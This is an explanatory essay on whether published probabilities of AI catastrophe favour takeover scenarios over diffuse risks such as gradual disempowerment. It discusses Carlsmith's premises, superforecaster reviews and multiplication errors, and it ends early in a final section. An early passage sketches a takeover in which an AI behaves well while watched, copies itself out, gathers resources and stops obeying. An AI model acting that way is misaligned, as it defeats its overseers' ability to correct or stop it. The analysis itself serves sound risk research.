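# Whether published estimates of AI risk favour dangers with a clear causal story

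## Published AI risk estimates and the charge against them

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability that it will end in catastrophe for humanity, which insiders call "p(doom)". A headline figure is the single probability that journalists, politicians and other researchers quote from a person, survey or report, usually without the reasoning behind it.

Numerical estimates of AI risk reached a wide public in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the odds of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put them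 as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

These four estimates measure different things. Hubinger named a deadline and a definite outcome, while Amodei's phrase includes neither. PauseAI, a campaign group, warns in its well-known *List of p(doom) values* that people use the term "p(doom)" differently and often leave out the time horizon. It adds that the term most often refers to AI taking over from humanity. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a single extinction probability can still be informative if the reader knows its time horizon, assumptions and evidence, and exactly which outcome it covers.

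Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, as an insurer does with car crashes, so a headline figure usually reports a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for arriving at such a figure. Hinton told CNN that people who offer these estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Even a careful estimate can be unstable. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to above 10% a year later. He admitted that his central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

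Surveys pool such beliefs but do not measure the risk itself. In 2023 a large survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. A newspaper could accurately report either 5% or 16% as the view of AI researchers.

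### Takeover and diffuse risk

Most of these numbers are estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also qualify.

One route there is takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control and humans lose it for good. For example, a company might let an AI system run its data centres and much of its research. Training rewarded the system for passing tests, but it actually pursues a different goal. It behaves well while people are watching, copies itself to outside servers, gathers money and computing power, and then stops obeying once nobody can switch it off. Anyone looking back could identify the system responsible and probably the week it took control.

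Diffuse risk is harm that builds up through many actors, incentives and institutions, with no single culprit or decisive event. In one example, firms replace staff with AI because their rivals do. Over thirty years, governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, and they need fewer clerks and soldiers. Courts and newspapers come to rely on AI systems that few people understand. Every step is legal, most are profitable, and every system does what its owner asked. By the end, voters could not reverse these changes even if they wanted to, and no one can say when they lost that ability. This version of diffuse risk is called gradual disempowerment, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts it with older accounts in which AI systems seize control quickly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different version, in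 which small AI-driven disruptions weaken economies and political systems until a modest shock causes a permanent collapse.

Whether diffuse risks count as existential depends partly on how the term is defined. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe many researchers borrow, as reserving the word "catastrophe" for a "single decisive event". Anyone who adopts that restriction excludes much of diffuse risk before estimating anything. The plain definition above doesn't have this restriction because it concerns only where humanity ends up.

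A related typology sorts AI risks into accident, misuse and structure. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes it as the most high-level typology of catastrophic AI risks. It goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that analysts were focusing too narrowly on accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In misuse, a person uses a working system for a harmful end, such as a disinformation campaign. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the incentives around it, so that even competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. For example, if AI helps states track each other's hidden nuclear missiles, each government has a reason to fire first in a crisis. This could lead to a war in which no AI system malfunctions and perhaps none is used in the fighting.

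Takeover fits best under accident risk, and diffuse risk mostly under structural risk, but the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective that an analyst can apply to any risk. Its example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Engineers had disabled the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors, so the crash was an accident with a structural cause. A takeover could have the same sort of cause if companies skipped safety work to keep up with competitors. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". The term "diffuse risk" avoids some of this problem because it describes harm that has many contributors and no decisive moment, and leaves open what started it.

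### Why a chain of steps suits takeover better

One common way to reach a number is a chain of premises. The estimator cuts an argument into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true, and multiplies. Here is an invented chain for takeover by 2050:

1. AI systems that can out-plan human institutions exist by 2050: 0.5.
2. If such systems exist, people deploy at least one whose goals differ from what its makers intended: 0.4.
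3. If people deploy it, it gains control that humans cannot take back: 0.5.

The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%. The advantage is that a critic can dispute one premise at a time. Someone who thinks the engineers will mostly get the goals right can change 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers the result to 5%. The drawback is that the product covers only the sequence of events the premises describe. Carlsmith, whose own chain has six premises, calls such a result a lower bound, because an AI system might seize power even if one of the premises were false.

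A slow AI catastrophe might come from any of five pressures: automation of work, dependence of governments on AI companies, loss of trust in information, concentration of wealth and military competition. If each has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe by itself, multiplying the five figures won't give the chance that at least one does so. That chance depends on how much the routes overlap. It is 25% if no two ever happen together, about 23% if they are independent, and 5% if they always happen together.

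In most diffuse stories, no single pressure is enough to cause the harm, which comes from combinations of pressures. Five pressures, each either present or absent, make 32 combinations, and an estimator would need a probability for each one and a judgment about which ones end in catastrophe. Real pressures also vary in degree and reinforce each other. The danger is no smaller for this, but it is hard to express as a short product of probabilities that other people can check.

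The two stories differ only in degree, though. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that catastrophic AI risks in general lack concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become such a threat. The three lines above leave out a lot of detail. For example, "gains control" could happen in dozens of ways. A determined estimator could also write a coarse chain for gradual disempowerment (AI replaces most human work, institutions stop responding to people, nobody manages to reverse it), with each line covering several overlapping routes.

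People can also estimate a risk without specifying a causal chain. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully follows its operators' goals. An interview summary by Robert Wiblin reports Duvenaud's probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, as 70% to 80%. So a headline estimate can include diffuse risk, and someone who takes that risk very seriously can give a high estimate.

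### Three claims inside one charge

Critics say that published estimates of AI risk favour dangers with a clear causal story. Their complaint combines three independent claims.

The omission claim is that headline figures leave out diffuse risks. The inflation claim is that a clear causal story makes a risk seem more likely than the evidence warrants. The selection claim is that the rules of forecasting determine which risks get a number at all. A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for settling whether the event has happened, and "humans gradually lost their influence" is hard to settle by any fixed date.

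An estimate can leave out some dangers without overstating the one it covers. In a footnote, Carlsmith says his 5% estimate excludes catastrophes that do not centre on AI systems seeking power, including ones in which AI empowers the wrong people. That leaves out a good deal, but it gives no reason to think 5% is too high for the scenario he assessed. If someone else quotes the figure as the total risk from AI, the mistake is theirs, and lowering Carlsmith's number would not correct it.

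Inflation can also occur without omission. A forecaster asked about catastrophe from any cause might consider slow causes too, but double her estimate because a vivid takeover story has just come to mind. Selection can occur without either mistake. If a forecasting site rejects every question it cannot settle by a set date, all the probabilities it publishes could be accurate, and it would still publish none for diffuse risks.

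The claims differ, so they need different evidence. Omission can be checked by reading the definition behind a figure, the exact question, and whatever respondents said about causes. The 2023 survey question does not restrict the cause, so its wording covers diffuse risks, though the researchers who answered may not have had them in mind. Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and had each choose one main cause from four. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers. Competitive pressures, a category that includes firms automating labour until people depend on AI, accounted for 10%. This is weak evidence about people. Kauk warns that the models probably echo their training data, including published polls, and the format offered no option for several causes working together. At most, the result suggests which causal story people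 tend to attach to the question when they write about the subject. Press coverage has a similar emphasis. Axios lists misuse, systems that evade human control, and AI that improves itself faster than people can follow as paths to catastrophe, but does not list a slow erosion of human influence.

Testing for inflation requires experiments on judgment. If people give a higher probability to the same event once someone describes it in more detail, or lists the ways it could happen, the description has raised their estimate without new evidence. Such experiments can show that a distortion exists and in which direction, but not how far any particular headline figure is off, because they cannot supply the correct probability of an AI takeover. Selection is easier to check, at least in principle, by reading the rules that forecasting sites and tournaments apply to proposed questions and seeing which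 questions they accept.

People who disagree about the charge mostly hold one of three positions:

- Diffuse risks are wrongly absent from the discussion, because, as Kasirzadeh argues, an accumulation of smaller harms can also end in existential catastrophe.
- Takeover earns its larger share, because slow disempowerment may stop short of everyone: *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would lose power too if their AI systems stayed loyal.
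- Nobody should compare such numbers at all, because, in the view of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they are guesses without a sound basis, and because Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, finds that a single probability hides how much of the uncertainty is plain ignorance.

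## The case that slow, systemic risks are left out

People who investigate a disaster usually ask who misused the technology or which part of it failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both questions cover only the last step of a causal chain that is often much longer. This focus favours remedies such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits, which do not address whatever pushed people towards the dangerous choice.

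Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading of its origins, Europe's railways helped cause it. Because railway timetables interlocked, governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise and could not mobilise partially. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could make a war more likely even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

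Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare systemic risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. If one skier had stayed at home, another would probably have triggered it. The same could be true of military AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. A government that reasons this way bases its decision on what its rivals do, so replacing one careless official or engineer would change little.

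An estimate of takeover risk can still account for racing between companies. Racing makes them more likely to deploy an AI system with unintended goals, so an estimator who worries about it can raise the probability of that step. A catastrophe in which no AI system ever seizes control is harder to estimate with a chain of premises.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh argues that writing on existential risk has concentrated on what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, small disruptions slowly build up until a modest shock triggers a permanent collapse.

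In one hypothesis, a single superintelligent AI has access to almost everything, and each resource it acquires helps it acquire the next. In the accumulative hypothesis, the harm comes from several systems, each affecting only some parts of society. For example, an AI trading program might unsettle markets while a different system floods the news with fabricated video, and the damage grows because worried investors act on the fabricated news.

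Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, people can no longer tell real evidence from fake, and criminals break into networks through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and already unstable markets crash. After years of disinformation, people distrust their governments' attempts to restore order, and governments are too busy with riots at home to coordinate internationally. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

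This scenario describes what could happen but doesn't indicate how likely it is. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right, but it doesn't give a probability for either. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak became a global emergency. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 reached almost every country, and most economies recovered within a few years.

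Her criticism of definitions is stronger. Toby Ord, who also published one of the best-known tables of existential risk probabilities, requires a single decisive event. In the passage she quotes, he adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, the point at which humanity failed. Someone estimating the probability of such a moment will naturally look for scenarios that contain one.

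How much this excludes depends on how strictly one reads Ord. Even a slow decline has a last date on which people could still reverse it, and one could call the passing of that date the decisive event, although nobody alive at the time would notice it. In Kasirzadeh's story, the attack on the power grids is an obvious candidate for the decisive event. A forecaster could write a question about that attack, or about a global collapse in the following year. Her accumulative hypothesis is therefore easier to estimate than its name suggests.

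### How gradual disempowerment reinforces itself

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without a triggering event. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because all three systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. If AI replaces people in most roles, these systems will no longer need them, and voting and buying will also lose much of their force.

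The first example is economic. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and payment for labour about 60%. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Once AI does the same work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses to rivals that don't. The change can begin before AI is able to do the work, because students and employers who expect it to take over a skill stop investing in that skill. This leaves fewer capable people and makes replacement easier.

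People might still grow richer during this process, through dividends or a state income, while their share of spending and decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Owning capital may not protect people enough. The paper cites a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

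States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Even a dictator in an oil state needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated security forces would not depend on them.

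The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas, customs and works of art have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that destroyed the community holding it tended to die out too. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep a harmful idea going without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but a cultural pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

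Each of these changes might be manageable if the other two systems could correct it. Voters could tax AI companies, for instance, or consumers could boycott them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the systems can just as easily carry damage:

1. A company replaces its staff with AI and becomes more profitable.
2. It spends some of the profit on lobbying against limits on AI, and on advertising that makes AI colleagues and companions seem normal.
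3. Weaker rules and friendlier public opinion let it and its competitors replace more people.
4. Those people have less money and less bargaining power with which to resist the next round.

Attempts to break the loop can shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them. If the government also decides which AI-made films and news people may see, to protect them from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe about the government.

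Some of these links have precedents. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes. But that example also counts against the loop, because governments eventually restricted smoking and public opinion turned against it. The links that had spread the damage later helped correct it. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that the correction came from people whose votes, taxes and labour still mattered. No past society could do without all three, so we cannot tell from history whether the loop would continue to the end.

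### Why a process like this rarely gets a number

The omission claim follows from these accounts in four steps:

1. A chain of premises needs a fixed order of events and an endpoint that people agree on.
2. Diffuse risks have feedback, many routes and no clear threshold.
3. Estimators therefore skip diffuse risks or put them under "other".
4. Readers take the resulting figure for the total risk.

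An estimator can fit feedback into a fixed order by dividing time into periods, so that the economy of 2030 affects the government of 2035, which affects the economy of 2040. But this takes many more estimates. If she tracks only whether people still control the economy, the culture and the state, and lets each depend on the condition of all three five years earlier, there are eight possible starting points. She then needs eight probabilities for each system, or 24 for every five-year period. Carlsmith's whole argument for takeover has six premises. Kasirzadeh accepts that accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically and hopes that computer simulations will help. She also calls their complexity an advantage because a complex model is more realistic, but such a model can also be much less likely to produce a number that anyone would quote.

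The lack of an agreed endpoint is a more serious obstacle. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that philosophers treat an existential catastrophe as a type of event but have no uniform account of which events qualify. One option she discusses is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. If this value fell by 1% a year, no single year would come close to a catastrophe, but about 63% of it would be gone after a century. The definition would cover this decline only if the whole century counted as one event.

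It is also hard to tell whether a change is permanent. Greaves points out that an observer who had just watched a dictatorship take over the world could not be certain that it would last. That observer would at least know when the dictatorship began. People can also disagree about whether the outcome is bad. Greaves argues that if another kind of intelligent and sentient being replaced humans, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same future, in which AI systems run everything, and give very different probabilities of catastrophe. They could disagree in this way about a takeover too, but a slow handover is easier to disagree about because the AI systems need not have done anything hostile.

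The evidence for the third step is mixed. Carlsmith left some kinds of catastrophe out of his estimate on purpose, and Kulveit and colleagues say that current discussions largely concentrate on deliberate misuse and on misaligned systems that act abruptly. But their claim is about discussions rather than estimates, and they also quote an exception. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) gave an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to its extinction, and placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. David Duvenaud, whose high estimate of doom came up earlier, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. So some of the people who worry most about slow risks do publish high estimates for them.

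Critch's estimate also supports part of the critics' case. He could give dates because he chose a definite endpoint, the death of the last humans, which he expected between 2040 and 2050. His figure leaves out a future in which people live on comfortably but have no say in anything. That outcome is the hardest to date, and Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss of human potential.

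The last step is a claim about readers, which a simple survey could test. Researchers could show people Carlsmith's 5% as newspapers might print it, ask what it covers, and count how many think it includes every way that AI could ruin the future. Many might well think so, since people usually quote a number without its qualifications.

### What an estimator misses by treating institutions separately

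Suppose a country's labour market, civil service and news media each have a 10% chance of slipping from human control by 2060, and that people can use any one they still control to correct the others. The probability of losing all three depends heavily on how much losing one raises the chance of losing the next.

| Assumption | Calculation | All three slip |
|---|---|---|
| The institutions are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |
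| The second follows the first 30% of the time, and the third follows both 50% of the time | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 1.5% |
| The second follows the first 60% of the time, and the third follows both 80% of the time | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 4.8% |
| They always slip together | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 10% |

Each institution has a 10% chance of being lost in every row. With the 60% and 80% figures, the chance of losing all three is 48 times what it would be if the losses were independent. Three experts could each study one institution, correctly report a 10% risk, and still be unable to tell which row describes their country.

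If Kulveit and colleagues are right, independence between the institutions' failures is a poor assumption. Failures can spread, as when a company with automated staff uses its profits to influence the government. The institutions can also fail together because all three have the same incentive to replace people with something cheaper. But neither point shows whether 30% or 60% is closer to the truth. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to track such interactions, and they leave open where the critical thresholds lie. Countries that live on oil revenue could provide some evidence about one link, how a state's income affects its treatment of citizens, but they would be an imperfect guide because they still rely on human officials and soldiers.

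Strong links between institutions also make the problem harder to notice. If the three institutions are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one slips from human control, and in most of those cases the other two would still be under control and could warn people. If they always slip together, the chance of any loss of control falls to 10%, but there is no partial failure to learn from.

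The example doesn't show that diffuse risk is large, because its 60% and 80% are invented. Takeover estimates can also rest on unmeasured links, as the invented chain did with its 0.4 and 0.5. But someone who builds a takeover chain writes down its conditional probabilities, whereas people assessing diffuse risks can assume independence without meaning to, because different specialists assess different harms. Kasirzadeh complains about this separation, saying that frameworks for social harms such as surveillance and job losses operate in isolation from those for catastrophic risks.

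### Whether the critique needs the term "structural risk"

Critics often describe the omitted risks as structural. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger, a computer scientist who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that calling a catastrophe an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He believes most of the people involved are only somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

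Krueger applies the term "structural risk" very broadly. He finds it even in the takeover stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, because the teams in those stories race each other and cut corners on safety. If the term is used this way, a headline estimate of takeover risk would already include a great deal of structural risk, so it would be unfair to say that the estimate leaves structural risk out.

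Replies to Krueger's post raised further doubts. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He was also unsure how much of the dispute was about the connotations of "accident" and how much was about the way disaster would come about. Rohin Shah thought "structural" sounded as if no particular person or organisation was at fault, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, which is awkward for him because he had objected to "accident" for excusing developers.

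A more damaging doubt came from Jess Whittlestone's co-writer on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, who later commented that labelling risks this way mostly adds an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". The co-writer added that when something goes wrong, the cause can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. Sorting risks by the cause that is "mostly" responsible requires a judgment that nobody has defined. A commenter in the same discussion suggested borrowing the law's gradations, which run from intent through recklessness and negligence to genuine accident. Krueger could then blame a company for recklessness without claiming that it intended harm.

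Most of the critique still holds without the category of structural risk. The calculation with three institutions uses only probabilities and the links between them. The account of gradual disempowerment rests on claims about wages, tax revenue and soldiers, which economists and political scientists can examine without deciding whether the risk is structural. Agreeing on an endpoint also remains difficult.

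Without the category of slow, systemic risks, critics need to name a specific route to catastrophe and show that a given estimate excludes it. They can do this with Carlsmith's 5% because he wrote down some of what he left out. If someone gives a number in an interview, critics would first have to ask which routes that person had in mind.

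## The case that takeover earns its larger share

A defender of the published estimates can accept critics' whole account of how slow harms build up and still think takeover deserves the higher number. They can argue that if a clear causal story made a risk seem too likely, the most detailed story would get the highest figure, yet people who split a takeover into steps and multiply the probabilities often get a low one. They can also argue that writers on takeover explain better than writers on diffuse risk why humans could not win control back.

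### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 5% covers catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Here are his six premises, paraphrased, with the probabilities he gave them in 2021. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

1. By 2070, people can build, at a cost that makes sense, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power over humans would help those plans: 65%.
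2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

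Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives 5.1%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios in which one of the premises is false, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

He gave brief reasons for each value. On premise 3, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but he thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems and that fear of lawsuits and public anger would make companies careful. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control.

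When Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022, he left the original probabilities for the six premises in the report, so readers can't tell which premise he had revised. Small changes could explain the increase, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the result from 5% to 12%. Subtracting ten points from each lowers it to about 2%. When he tried his own low-end and high-end values, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

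Small errors can therefore greatly change the result of a chain like this, in either direction. Anyone who argues that multiplying makes a risk look too small has to show that people tend to err on the low side.

Carlsmith had also considered that his story might be too persuasive. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He added that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, but admitted he did so only hazily.

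### What the superforecasters made of the same argument

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, later recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for a review of his report. The reviewers were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range forecasts. In September 2022, 21 of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, gave probabilities for the six premises without conferring. They then challenged each other's answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could revise their forecasts in a final round in May 2023.

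The table compares the final medians with Carlsmith's values. The running products show the chance that every premise so far is true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
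| 4. Power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters rated the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. The cumulative probabilities are still close after premise 4, at 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises, which cover what follows a trillion dollars of damage. Given that damage, Carlsmith's values imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' imply 2%.

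This is some evidence against the inflation claim. The superforecasters read a detailed causal story and found its opening more believable than its author did, but they still gave its ending a very low probability. However, no comparison group estimated the risk without reading the story, so we don't know whether it raised the superforecasters' estimates.

Their answers to premise 6 are also ambiguous. Someone could give 40% because they doubt that humans would fare badly under AI rule, or because they think a future run by AI might be valuable in its own right. Carlsmith considered this premise largely a matter of ethics and was reluctant to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates to about 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

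### Why 0.2% and 1% can both be right

The superforecasters also gave a probability for the whole argument, and the final median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the steps. This gap doesn't by itself confirm that splitting the argument into steps lowered the number, because the product of a group's medians can differ from its overall median even when each person's probabilities multiply correctly.

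Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability of each step in a two-step event. The first gives the steps 100% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 100%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two estimates gives 10%, 10% and 1%, which have a median of 10%. The two methods differ by a factor of ten even though nobody has made a mistake.

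The gap was reversed in the first round. The medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9%, while the median for the whole argument was 0.3%. If the steps had lowered people's estimates, the product should have been the lower figure.

The individual answers are more useful. In the first round, 18 forecasters gave a plain number for the whole argument, and for 13 of them it was roughly the product of their own six figures. Most of them had probably just multiplied, so we can learn little from their overall figures about what they would have said without the steps. Two forecasters gave far more than their product. One put the whole argument at 15%, although that forecaster's six figures multiply to 0.4%, and the other put it at 5%, with a product of less than 0.01%. They may have thought the chain understated the risk, though they may instead have been answering a broader question than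 the one Good Judgment asked.

Good Judgment also asked a separate question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what humans can across a wide range of tasks. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential because it had lost control of AGI. It is tempting to set this 6% beside the 1% as proof that people worry more when nobody makes them go through six steps. But the questions differ in several ways:

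- The 6% takes AGI for granted, while the 1% includes the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems in time.
- The 6% allows another 130 years for the catastrophe.
- The 6% covers any loss of control over AGI, while the 1% requires all six premises to be true.
- AGI seems to be a higher bar than Carlsmith's systems. The superforecasters gave it a 40% chance of existing by 2070, against 80% for his.

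Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe by 2200. This figure is rough because it again multiplies medians. But it is much closer to 1%, and the later deadline and wider definition could easily explain the remaining gap.

### When multiplying makes a risk look too small

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. Carlsmith had given the premises 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Even that seemed a bit low to him, partly because he suspected he hadn't allowed enough for the "multi-stage fallacy".

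Yudkowsky had illustrated this fallacy with a forecast about Donald Trump, which the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* retells. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

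The low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. On this account, Silver's mistake was in his estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has already won four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances of winning the fifth and sixth should be higher.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. The first safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, the odds are nine to one that the world is careless, so the chance that the second fails too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%, but someone who forgets to update would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%. With three safeguards, the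 correct figure is 36.5%, and the same mistake gives 12.5%.

Treating connected failures as separate understates the danger, as in the earlier example of three institutions. A critic who objects to this in estimates of diffuse risk must also object to it in estimates of takeover risk.

Yudkowsky named two further errors. People may treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it, and they tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, multiplying them gives about 74%. An estimator who thinks 95% sounds arrogant and writes 80% for each step instead gets about 26%.

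Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought its framing made this worse. The six premises encourage a reader to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. But humanity is safe only if nobody ever releases a system that can take over, and many companies and governments may be in a position to release one. High probabilities might then be justified, even though they feel overconfident. Lifland wanted estimators to start from what a safe world would require and ask how likely we are to get there. Carlsmith replied that this would bring in misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI, which his report didn't cover.

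The framing matters because multiplying probabilities lowers the estimate for whichever outcome needs every step to happen. In Carlsmith's argument that outcome is catastrophe, but it can also be survival. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which humanity must survive superintelligent AI every year for a century. Someone who knows nothing about a given year might give it a 99% chance of going well, which sounds cautious. Over 100 years, this implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

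Lists of alternative routes can have a similar effect, which *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* treats as the same fallacy in reverse. If a critic lists ten slow routes to disaster, gives each a 5% chance and assumes they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. People can also overrate a long chain by failing to multiply the probabilities of its steps, an error that *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses.

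### Testing the objection on real estimates

Multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid arithmetic, so the objection has to be about the numbers people put in.

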